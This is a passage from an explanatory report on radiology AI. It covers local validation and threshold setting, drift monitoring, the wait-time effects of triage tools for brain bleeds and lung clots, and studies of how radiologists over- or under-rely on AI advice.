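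These are mostly changes in ranking, so they would not have shown what happened in Scotland. The algorithms date from before mid-2021, but later research has not reversed the general finding. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, from 2025, covers six more recent models. All six did somewhat worse on external data, and specificity often fell the most.

In October, *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reported more encouraging results on ranking from a study in which researchers trained a model called PI-CAI-2B on 18,471 scans and tested it on three outside groups of men. Its AUC was 0.86 in PRIME, a group of 476 men having a diagnostic scan, 0.89 in the screening group STHLM3-MRI, and 0.84 in a second screening group, IP1-PROSTAGRAM.

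But the same high-specificity threshold had opposite effects on unnecessary biopsies in the two screening groups. In STHLM3-MRI, the model found about 26% more high-grade cancers than unassisted radiologists, but with more than twice as many unnecessary biopsies. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, it found about as many significant cancers as the radiologists, but with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. Part of this difference may come from how cautious the radiologists in each group were, since the model was compared with them.

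At a fixed threshold, a tool can also keep its accuracy in some places and lose it in others. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* tested Mia, the product from the Scottish study, on 275,900 mammograms. Across three makes of machine in the UK, its sensitivity stayed between 76.9% and 79.9% and its specificity between 89.2% and 89.9%. One of the three makes was Hologic. The Scottish service also used Hologic machines, but of a model on which the developer had never evaluated the tool. A buyer therefore can't assume that a good result on one machine will hold on another, even if the same manufacturer made both.

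### Running a test before radiologists use the tool

A local validation tests a tool on a hospital's own patients and equipment. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on measuring AI performance, advises this even for products that already have European certification. The hospital should decide beforehand which results would make it reject the tool. Otherwise, enthusiastic managers may find reasons to go ahead anyway, as Urbanside's managers did with three of their five pilots.

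A hospital that wants to test a mammography screening tool should use every eligible examination from a fixed period, because a radiologist who picks cases by hand will tend to choose clear examples. The hospital also needs to count the images that the tool can't handle. In the Swiss study, Blum and colleagues had to leave out 4,256 examinations from a site whose machine was incompatible with the tool, and another 485 that the tool could not process.

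The hospital then has to establish the correct answers without looking at the AI results. For cancer, this means biopsies and at least a year of follow-up, so the test has to use mammograms that are at least a year old. For other findings, a better scan can help establish the answer. Basar and colleagues checked chest X-rays against a CT taken within two days for conditions that change quickly, and within 14 days for the rest. They also asked radiologists whether each abnormality on the CT was visible on the X-ray, so that the tool would not be marked wrong for missing something the X-ray does not show. However, doctors order CTs mainly for patients they are worried about, so the test contained more disease than an ordinary day's X-rays.

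Before radiologists start using the tool, the hospital can also run it silently on new examinations. The software analyses each scan as it arrives, and the hospital saves the results without showing them to radiologists. A silent run shows whether the right images reach the software and how long the results take. It puts no patient at risk, and because the tool doesn't influence the radiologists' reports, the hospital can compare its results with theirs. It can't show how radiologists will respond once they see the results.

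The hospital should check the tool's results separately for each machine and software version, and for groups such as older women or women with dense breasts, because an overall average can hide differences between them. In Scotland, a single recall rate for all three years would not have shown the jump after the update.

If the threshold doesn't fit, someone has to choose a new threshold using one set of cases and check it on another. The Scottish researchers gave the vendor 16,204 examinations to set the threshold, then measured the result on 45,444 that the vendor had not used.

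Choosing a threshold involves a value judgment that a formula can hide. Blum and colleagues used a common rule, the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This gives a percentage point of each equal weight. In a screening programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, one more point of specificity avoids about 10 false alarms per 1,000 women screened, while one more point of sensitivity catches 0.06 more cancers. A hospital using this rule would therefore accept up to about 166 extra false alarms to catch one more cancer. Doctors and patients might reasonably set a different limit.

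DeVries suggests that vendors could let users set the threshold, but expects that many centres would lack the data or technical skill to do it well. The chest X-ray tool that Basar and colleagues tested gave them only yes-or-no results at its preset threshold, and nobody can work out a better threshold without the underlying scores.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the test includes 50 women with cancer and the tool flags 45 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 50 women might have given a different figure. The Wilson method, which Basar and colleagues also used, gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true sensitivity in about 95% of such tests:

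interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the measured sensitivity, n is the number of women with cancer, and z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the range is (0.938 ± 0.092) ÷ 1.077, or roughly 79% to 96%. From this result, the hospital can't tell whether the tool is better than most radiologists or misses a fifth of all cancers.

| Women with cancer | Flagged | 95% confidence interval | Consecutive mammograms needed at 6 cancers per 1,000 |
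|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | about 3,300 |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | about 8,300 |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | about 33,000 |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% | about 83,000 |

Accuracy estimates for subgroups are even less precise, because each machine or age group has only some of the cancers. In the four-hospital study, the chest X-ray tool found 19 of 21 cases of pneumothorax, which gives a confidence interval of 71% to 97% for its sensitivity. One of the hospitals had no cases, and another had one.

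A very small test can make a tool seem more accurate than it is. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the plan for a Brazilian trial, describes a retrospective check on 1,092 X-rays followed by a live phase with 30 cases, which found no statistically significant differences. Thirty cases can reveal a broken connection or a major failure, but even if a tool got all 30 right, its true error rate could still be about 10%.

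False alarms are much easier to measure because there are many healthy patients. With 1,000 healthy women and a measured specificity of 90%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 88% to 92%. The quickest check is to count how many examinations the tool flags, which a hospital can do before any diagnoses are confirmed. Of the first 200 women in a clinic like the Scottish one, the tool at its preset threshold would have flagged about 95, while radiologists would have recalled about 10, a difference that staff could have noticed within days.

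Even a small hospital can therefore find out whether a tool raises far too many alarms, but it needs years of data or help from others to measure how many cancers the tool misses. Hospitals with the same machines could pool their cases. DeVries proposes a national framework with representative datasets for setting thresholds.

### Monitoring for drift

A tool that passes its test can become less accurate later, as patients, machines or imaging protocols change. Specialists call this drift, although the Scottish jump was sudden. A hospital can catch much of it by charting each week how many examinations the tool flags on each machine, and by repeating part of the test after every software update. The chart can stay stable while accuracy falls, because the tool could flag the same number of people but more of the wrong ones.

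The American College of Radiology (2026) announced its first practice guidance for imaging AI, which it wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Under the guidance, hospitals should keep a list of every AI tool and version in use, test each one locally before deployment, monitor it for drift and decide in advance when to switch it off. Hospitals can earn a quality designation for following such steps.

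The College also runs a monitoring registry, Assess-AI, which it launched in November 2024 (American College of Radiology, 2024). Hospitals send it the AI results, the radiologists' reports with patients' identities removed, and details of the equipment. Language models then extract the findings from each report, and the registry calculates how often the AI and the report agree (American College of Radiology, *Request Support*). A hospital can investigate the disagreements and compare its figures with those of other hospitals that use AI for the same purpose.

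This is an inexpensive way to follow thousands of cases, but the radiologist's report is a weak reference standard. The registry records an agreement when the radiologist and the tool both miss a fracture, or when the radiologist accepts the tool's mistake. If a department's radiologists accepted every result, its tool would appear excellent. The registry is better at detecting change, because a sudden fall in agreement suggests that something has happened to the tool, the images or the radiologists. By the 2026 announcement, it covered bone age and a range of urgent findings, but the College did not list lung nodules or breast cancer among its uses.

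It is unclear how many hospitals test their AI locally or monitor it continuously. Some do, but the published examples come largely from teaching hospitals and organised screening programmes with researchers on hand. Thousands of US imaging facilities already send data to the College's older registries, according to AHRA, an association of imaging managers. This should make it easier for them to join Assess-AI, but it is weak evidence of how many check their AI.

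## What happens when AI moves urgent scans, such as suspected brain bleeds, up the queue?

A hospital that tests a triage tool has to measure waiting times as well as accuracy. Much of the research concerns bleeding inside the skull (intracranial hemorrhage). Radiologists at some hospitals opened flagged scans hours earlier than they otherwise would have, while reports at other hospitals took as long as before. The result depends mainly on how long scans were already waiting and on whether the tool reordered the list or only displayed an alert.

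### Why a brain bleed is urgent

A brain bleed can occur in the brain itself, in its fluid-filled cavities, or between the membranes that surround it. Of people who bleed into the brain, 40 to 50% die within 30 days, about half of them in the first 24 hours (Kotovich, Twig and colleagues, 2023, *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*). A bleed can keep growing and do permanent damage within a few hours. Doctors can treat it by reversing the effect of blood-thinning drugs, lowering the patient's blood pressure or operating. They also have to rule out a bleed before they give a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug.

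Some bleeds are much less urgent. A chronic subdural hemorrhage, a collection of old blood under the brain's outer membrane, may have been there for weeks.

*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) describes how urgent head CTs reached radiologists at an academic hospital in Chicago that used Aidoc's software. The hospital's system sent every urgent head CT to the software automatically, and the result came back in under three minutes on average. If the software flagged a suspected bleed, it moved the scan up the worklist, and a small window with selected images of the bleed flashed on the radiologist's screen. The radiologist could open the scan immediately, finish the current one first, or decide from the images that the flagged scan could wait.

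### Who gains and who waits longer

Suppose a radiologist has eight head CTs waiting, each takes 6 minutes to read, and the only patient with a bleed is last. That patient waits 42 minutes. If a tool moves the scan to the front, the radiologist reads it at once, but the other seven patients each wait 6 minutes longer, which also adds up to 42 minutes. If one of those seven also had a bleed and the tool missed it, the new order would delay that patient's diagnosis. If no other scans are waiting when one arrives, the radiologist can open it straight away with or without the tool.

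Researchers at the FDA have worked out the trade-off for longer periods. The equations of Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, become fairly simple for one radiologist who finishes each scan before turning to a flagged one. Scans arrive at random, reading times vary around an average of S minutes, the radiologist is busy for a share b of the time, and the tool flags a share f of the scans:

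average wait without AI = bS ÷ (1 − b)

average wait if flagged = bS ÷ (1 − fb)

average wait if unflagged = bS ÷ [(1 − fb) × (1 − b)]

With an average reading time of 6 minutes and a tool that flags a tenth of scans, the waits are:

| Share of time the radiologist is busy | Without AI | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 min | 3 min | 6 min |
| 80% | 24 min | 5 min | 26 min |
| 95% | 114 min | 6 min | 126 min |

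Patients whose scans the AI flags wait about 3 minutes less in the quiet department and nearly 108 minutes less in the busiest one. In the busiest department, every unflagged patient waits 12 minutes longer.

The average wait over all patients stays the same in each row, because reordering doesn't give the radiologist more time. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) notes that putting quick jobs first can shorten a queue's average wait. Scans with bleeds usually take longer to read than normal ones, so moving them forward would, if anything, lengthen the average slightly.

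Patients with other emergencies can also wait longer. Mastrianni and her co-authors simulated a department with one tool for blocked brain arteries and another for subdural bleeds, but none for subarachnoid bleeds, which lie under the brain's middle membrane. Patients with the first two conditions waited less, but those with subarachnoid bleeds waited considerably longer, although these bleeds can be just as urgent.

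A tool that flags too many scans also helps urgent patients less, because false alarms join the front of the queue. In a simulation with only the artery tool and a radiologist who was busy 80% of the time, patients with blocked arteries gained most when the tool falsely flagged about a fifth of the scans without a blockage. With more false flags, their gain shrank and the delay for patients with subdural bleeds rose from under 15 minutes to about 50. These figures assume that each scan takes half an hour to read, and no hospital has yet supplied the data to check the model with several diseases and tools.

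### Why some hospitals saved time and others didn't

Ginat's results from Chicago fit the queue calculation well. He measured how long each of 8,723 scans waited before a radiologist opened it.

| | Average wait, unflagged | Average wait, flagged | Median wait, unflagged | Median wait, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients | 85 min | 72 min | 16 min | 14 min |
| Patients on the wards | 390 min | 352 min | 298 min | 298 min |
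| Outpatients | 674 min | 70 min | 326 min | 35 min |

Radiologists already opened half of the emergency scans within about a quarter of an hour, so a flag could save little time, and the difference in the averages could be due to chance. Outpatient scans normally waited for hours because other patients' scans came first. The flag moved a few of them out of that slow queue, though only 39 outpatient scans were flagged. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) had reported the same pattern with an earlier tool that upgraded "routine" head CTs to urgent. Radiologists diagnosed the upgraded scans in a median of 19 minutes, compared with 512 for those left as routine.

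Both studies compared flagged scans with unflagged ones, but the two groups also differ in other ways. For example, a doctor who is worried about a patient may phone the radiologist. Comparing scans from before and after the tool arrived avoids this problem, but staffing and the number of scans change over time.

How long scans wait also depends on the form of the alert. O'Neill and colleagues tried a pop-up window, then a flag on the worklist, then reordering the worklist itself. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, the pop-up and the flag had no effect on waiting times. With reordering, scans the AI marked as positive waited 12.0 minutes, against 15.5 for the others. The gain was largest for scans that doctors had ordered as routine.

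This probably explains the disappointing results in Basel, where the software showed an alert but did not reorder the worklist. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images* (Seyam, Weikert and colleagues, 2022) compared the year before the tool arrived with the year after. Reports took 60 minutes before and 63 minutes after, according to *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* (Yee). Basel's radiologists phone the emergency department before they write the report, so the time to that call is a better measure. It fell from 70 to 63 minutes for scans with a bleed, but the margins of error overlap.

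At the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Cody Savage and colleagues also tested a pop-up alert. In a study planned in advance, radiologists read 3,716 scans without AI and 6,238 with it. Reports on scans with bleeds took an average of 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 with it, according to *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024). Moving these scans up the queue could have saved much of that time, unless radiologists spent most of it reading the scans and writing the reports.

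Some newer results are more favourable. Kim, Jang and Oh found that radiologists at a Korean hospital read scans with bleeds earlier in the day's reading order after the software was introduced, and were no less accurate. Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* that average reporting time fell by 26.6 minutes in a French teleradiology network, where radiologists read scans remotely.

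The French figure is hard to attribute to triage, because it covers all patients and only 12% of them had a bleed. Moving those patients up the queue can shorten their wait, but it lengthens the wait for others. Radiologists may have read faster because they could see the AI's results, or the network may have had more staff or fewer scans in June 2021 than in June 2020, early in the pandemic. For the patients with bleeds, about 35 in each period, the wait before a radiologist assessed the scan fell by 31 minutes, but that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Avicenna.AI, the company that makes the tool.

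Comparing the software's speed with the radiologist's is an even weaker measure of delays. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that the AI's result was ready about 59 minutes before the radiologist's, but this shortens the patient's wait only if somebody acts on the AI's result.

### The same problem with clots in the lungs

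Hospitals also use triage tools for pulmonary embolism, an emergency in which a blood clot blocks an artery in the lungs. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 chest CTs at the University of Chicago from before and after the hospital introduced Aidoc's tool for these clots. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report for patients who had a clot.

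| | Before AI | With AI | Time saved | Saving predicted by the queue model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 8 am to 5 pm | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min | 2.1 min |

During working hours, a new scan of any type arrived every 2.2 minutes on average, compared with every 3.2 minutes at other times. This modest difference in workload was enough to determine whether the tool had a measurable benefit.

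The model's predictions look very close, but they assume that three radiologists were on duty. The hospital's timestamps couldn't show how many there were, and the department's radiologists said three or four. With four, the model predicts almost no time saved, even during working hours. The model therefore explains very well how two similar hospitals can get opposite results, but its match with this hospital is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers also had to discard 5,327 scans, almost a third of the total, because staff had entered a completion time later than the report time.

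Thompson and her co-authors list earlier studies that conflict in the same way. One found a saving of 12 minutes, while two others found savings of 7 and 8 minutes that could have been due to chance. The largest effect was for clots that turn up on scans ordered for another reason. In one study of these, the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, but another found no significant change.

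### Which bleeds do the tools miss?

| Where | Scans | Share with a bleed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | 3,017 | 14.3% | 87.2% | 93.9% | 70.5% |
| Chicago | 8,723 | about 20% | 88.4% | 96.1% | 85.9% |
| Emory University | 48,208 | 6.5% | 81.5% | 97.4% | about 69% |
| US veterans' teleradiology service | 61,704 | 2.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% | 21.1% |

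The last row comes from *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024), in which Andrew Del Gaizo and colleagues tested Avicenna.AI's CINA. Nearly four out of five of its flags were wrong, mostly because few of these patients had bleeds. If bleeds had been as common as they were in Basel, about 61% of the flags from an equally accurate tool would have been right.

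The rarity of bleeds can't explain the low sensitivity, however. Avicenna.AI's tool found 97.3% of bleeds in the French network, compared with 75.6% in the American study. The French figure is based on only about 35 patients with bleeds, and the tool's results were checked against the readings of two neuroradiologists, whereas the American study used the radiologists' reports.

The Emory results show that a tool is more likely to miss small or chronic bleeds. Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, found that the software detected 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 millimetres but 75.2% of small ones. It detected 86.8% of acute bleeds and 66.8% of chronic ones. Its overall sensitivity was 12 percentage points below the 93.6% the company had reported to the FDA, although its specificity was 5 points higher. *Diagnostic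 performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, which covers 45 studies, reports that sensitivity usually falls by 7 to 8% in real use.

Missing an old bleed matters less in a triage tool, since the patient can usually wait. Seyam and his colleagues therefore accepted that the Basel software found only 9 of 27 chronic subdural bleeds. They were more concerned that it missed 7 of 31 acute subarachnoid bleeds. Bleeds from burst aneurysms are the most likely to recur and kill, but all seven missed bleeds were in the grooves on the brain's surface, where the cause is usually something else.

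False alarms often come from things that resemble blood or change the brain's appearance. In Basel, 24% came from earlier surgery or strokes, 20% from image artefacts and 15% from tumours. Some had no visible cause, including a large flagged area at the opening in the base of the skull. Voter, Meram and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, found that errors were more common in patients who had had brain surgery, but couldn't explain why Aidoc's software did worse in their hospital than elsewhere. According to AuntMinnie's *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?*, the software raised 74 false alarms and missed 27 bleeds on about 3,600 scans, while the neuroradiologist who originally read them raised 4 false alarms and missed 6 bleeds.

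A triage tool can be useful without being as accurate as a neuroradiologist, because a radiologist still reads every scan. Urbanside's managers made the same argument for their chest triage tool. The argument holds as long as false alarms do little harm and radiologists read unflagged scans just as carefully.

### What a false alarm costs

Radiologists can reject many flags quickly. In Chicago they could compare the images in the pop-up window with the scan, and in Basel most false alarms were so easy to recognise that they did not disrupt the work. A radiologist who can see that a piece of skull is missing can easily recognise a white streak at the edge of the old surgical site as a false alarm.

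At the veterans' service, radiologists took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read a scan without a bleed if the AI had falsely flagged it and 8 minutes 38 seconds if it hadn't. With 4,464 false flags, the extra minute adds up to about 77 hours over 14 months, or nearly 4 minutes for every bleed the tool correctly flagged. The false flags may not have caused all of this extra time, because a scan with calcium deposits or signs of an old operation would probably take longer to read anyway.

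Curtis Langlotz described this kind of slowdown to Imaging Technology News. In a busy emergency department, an extra minute on some scans may be worthwhile if the AI helps radiologists reach a bleed 20 minutes earlier. But a radiologist who would have opened the scan promptly anyway gains little and still has to deal with the false alarms.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of 65 radiologists at a teleradiology service. Only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 10.8% said the tool made them faster. Half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two people (3.1%) trusted it when it disagreed. Some said they had to consult colleagues about false alarms, or that the result arrived after they had dictated the report. *VA National Teleradiology Program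 Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool returned an error instead of a result for 5.5% of scans.

A false alarm can also end up in the report. With AI, radiologists in Alabama wrongly reported a bleed in about 7 of every 1,000 patients who didn't have one, compared with about 2 without AI (specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%). These patients may have to stay in hospital for a second scan, or go without blood thinners they need.

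### Does an unflagged scan get less attention?

Radiologists could start to assume that a scan without a flag is normal. Seyam and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security" and recommend not using the software for the most severe trauma cases unless the hospital has clear rules for using it. In Basel, a radiologist is already at the scanner for those patients, so the software couldn't save time and could mislead the radiologist by failing to flag an abnormal scan.

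Radiologists can be tempted to skim unflagged scans because so few contain a bleed. In the veterans' service, the figure was only about 1 in 137, so a radiologist who began to skim them would rarely discover a mistake.

There is little sign that this happened. In Del Gaizo's survey, 4 of the 65 radiologists (6.2%) said they looked less thoroughly at scans the AI had labelled negative. Radiologists may not notice or admit to such a habit, but their reading times also show little sign of it. They spent an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds on unflagged scans without a bleed, slightly more than the 8 minutes 25 seconds for scans without a bleed before the tool arrived. In Alabama, radiologists found 98.6% of bleeds without AI and 98.9% with it.

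If the AI helped radiologists notice some bleeds but made them overlook others, their overall sensitivity might not change. A direct test would take the bleeds that the tool misses and compare how often radiologists find them with and without seeing its result. The veterans' study can't make this comparison because it treated the radiologists' reports as the correct answers.

### Did any patients do better?

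In Basel, 16.4% of patients with a bleed died before the tool was introduced and 16.8% after. Seyam and colleagues doubt that faster detection alone can reduce deaths while most bleeds have no specific treatment.

Kotovich and colleagues compared 289 patients who had brain bleeds at an Israeli hospital in 2017 with 298 in 2019, after the hospital introduced Aidoc's software. The share who died within 30 days fell from 27.7% to 17.5%, and patients left hospital with slightly less disability. Deaths from heart attacks and from strokes caused by blocked arteries, for which the hospital did not use the tool, did not fall.

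It's doubtful that the software prevented a third of the deaths, because the time to a CT report fell by only about an eighth, a change that could be due to chance. Fewer patients were taking blood thinners in the second period (29% compared with 42%), although the researchers adjusted for this.

The death rates themselves also appear too high, especially the first. The counts in the paper suggest that the researchers left out patients who survived the first 30 days but died later, 61 from the first period and 23 from the second. The first group had more of these later deaths because the researchers had followed it for longer. Counting those patients as 30-day survivors gives death rates of 63 of 289 (21.8%) and 48 of 298 (16.1%). In a simple comparison, the difference between these rates could well be due to chance.

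Other studies measured intermediate outcomes, such as how quickly scans were reported. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* cites one by Davis and colleagues in which reporting time fell from 67 to 59 minutes and length of stay from 471 to 425 minutes. Reporting scans 8 minutes sooner is unlikely to shorten a stay by 46 minutes on its own, so either the alerts also helped staff in some other way or something else had changed.

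The link between faster alerts and faster treatment is clearer for blocked brain arteries, which doctors can often reopen with a tube threaded through a blood vessel. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a hospital study in which AI was associated with notifying the treatment team 22 minutes earlier and starting the procedure 23 minutes earlier. The earlier alert seems to have brought treatment forward by about as much. In Basel, by contrast, the average time between the scan and the emergency department calling in other specialists was 166 minutes before the tool was introduced and 163 minutes afterward.

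## How often do radiologists follow wrong AI advice or reject right advice?

In experiments, radiologists have often followed wrong AI advice and rejected right advice. In one mammography study, they rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and graded most mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. The rates in ordinary hospital work are largely unknown, because a hospital can easily record whether a radiologist agreed with a tool but seldom learns which of them was right.

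### Two errors behind one accuracy figure

Following wrong AI advice is called automation bias or over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance or, by some researchers, algorithmic aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes both problems and questions the common assumption that people and software will catch each other's mistakes.

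Suppose a tool answers yes or no and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A radiologist who accepts every answer is right in 900 cases. Her colleague overrules 90 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 90 of the 900 right ones, so he is right in 90 + 810 = 900 cases too. Both score 90%, although she never corrects the tool and he catches nearly all its mistakes. If a is the share of advice that is right, r the share of right advice a radiologist rejects, and f the share of wrong advice she follows, then:

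accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)(1 − f)

The more accurate the tool, the less the total error rate depends on f, the share of its wrong answers that radiologists follow. If a tool is right 95% of the time, following every wrong answer adds 5 percentage points to the error rate, and so does rejecting about one in 19 of its right answers.

Measuring either error also requires knowing what the radiologist would have concluded without the tool. If she and the tool both miss a faint cancer, she may well have missed it anyway.

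### When the suggestion is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories, the standard grades for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had only simulated one. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the results:

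| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested the right category, all three groups still chose a different one about a fifth of the time. Experience had almost no effect on how often radiologists made that error, but it had a large effect on how they handled wrong suggestions.

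With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, these rates give an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. If only one suggestion in 20 had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the two groups would have scored about 77% and 80%, and it would have been easy to overlook how differently they handled wrong advice.

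The drop isn't all due to deference to the AI, since the radiologists would probably have misgraded some of the 12 mammograms without any advice. The AI was also wrong unusually often, and radiologists who saw that many wrong suggestions at work might soon stop trusting the tool, as the breast radiologists at Urbanside did.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a test in which nine readers looked for aneurysms on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries, with and without AI marks. Aneurysms are bulges in a weakened artery wall that can burst. On the scans with false marks, the inexperienced readers rated the arteries as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced.

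These numbers are small, but they make it doubtful that a second look is enough. Some of the false marks were on harmless features that look like aneurysms, such as a normal widening where a small artery branches off. An inexperienced reader may mistake one for an aneurysm even after zooming in.

Radiologists may be deferring to second opinions in general rather than to AI in particular. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label.

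### How an ideal reader would combine two opinions

By planting errors in AI advice, researchers can measure how far people follow bad advice, but not how much a radiologist should change their own estimate when a tool gives, say, a 40% chance of disease. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of a study that first appeared in 2023, compares radiologists with an ideal reader who makes the best use of both the radiologist's own judgment and the AI's prediction.

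The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. For each possible finding, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. The AI was an academic neural network that used only the X-ray. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

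The ideal reader follows Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write using odds. Odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.

new odds = own odds × (chance of this AI score if the finding is present ÷ chance of this score if it is absent)

Both chances have to come from patients whose X-rays look the same to this radiologist, because she and the AI are looking at the same image, and a shadow that worries her will often raise the AI's score too. If she treats the score as completely new evidence, she counts that shadow twice. Agarwal and his co-authors call this "signal dependence neglect".

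Radiologists can also give the AI's evidence too little weight, which the researchers call "automation neglect". They measure it with two exponents:

reported odds = (own odds)^d × (AI's ratio)^b

An ideal reader gives full weight to both the AI (b = 1) and their own reading (d = 1), and uses the ratio that allows for the overlap between the two. In the version that best fitted the radiologists, they gave their own reading nearly full weight (d = 0.88) and the AI about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent evidence (b = 0.26), using a ratio that ignored the overlap.

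Two invented patients show what these mistakes do.

| | Patient A, strong AI score | Patient B, lukewarm AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own estimate | 20% (odds 0.25) | 60% (odds 1.5) |
| AI's ratio among all patients | 8 | 2 |
| AI's ratio among patients who look the same to her | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ideal reader's answer | 33% | 43% |
| Answer if she double-counts and gives the AI full weight | 67% | 75% |
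| Answer with the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated | 34% | 63% |

For patient A, the ideal reader calculates odds of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or a probability of 33%. The radiologist makes two mistakes that almost cancel out. She starts from a ratio that is far too high, 8 instead of 2, but gives it so little weight that she ends up at 34%.

Radiologists can go wrong by ignoring the overlap between their own reading of an X-ray and the AI's. Patient B's X-ray already looks suspicious to the radiologist, and the AI gives it a middling score. That score is twice as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, so on its own it is a mild reason for concern. But when an X-ray looks suspicious to the radiologist and the patient has the disease, the AI usually gives a much higher score. The middling score should therefore lower her estimate of the chance of disease to 43%. Instead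 she raises it to 63%, and would have done better without the AI. The researchers estimate that ignoring the overlap moves a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases.

### Why the average effect was close to zero

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its score with a radiologist's unaided estimate reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's and they took 4% longer. Clinical history, which the AI did not receive, reduced their error by 4%.

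The average effect on accuracy was zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI rated a finding as very unlikely, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also improved accuracy when radiologists had been unsure, and reduced it when they had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled the finding out.

This makes the study easier to reconcile with Dratsch's. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight on average still moves towards its advice when it is wrong. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Agarwal and his colleagues reserve "automation bias" for people who give the AI more weight than their own evidence, whereas Dratsch studied what happens when the advice is wrong.

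Newer work mostly supports the idea that people give AI advice too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analysed the radiologists' data alongside a new experiment and found this in both, even though the AI was often more accurate than the people using it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) works out mathematically when assistance helps, when it does harm and when the AI should decide alone. The answer depends on how capable the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. The lack of an average benefit from AI assistance also extends beyond chest X-rays. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies on three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement for junior or senior radiologists.

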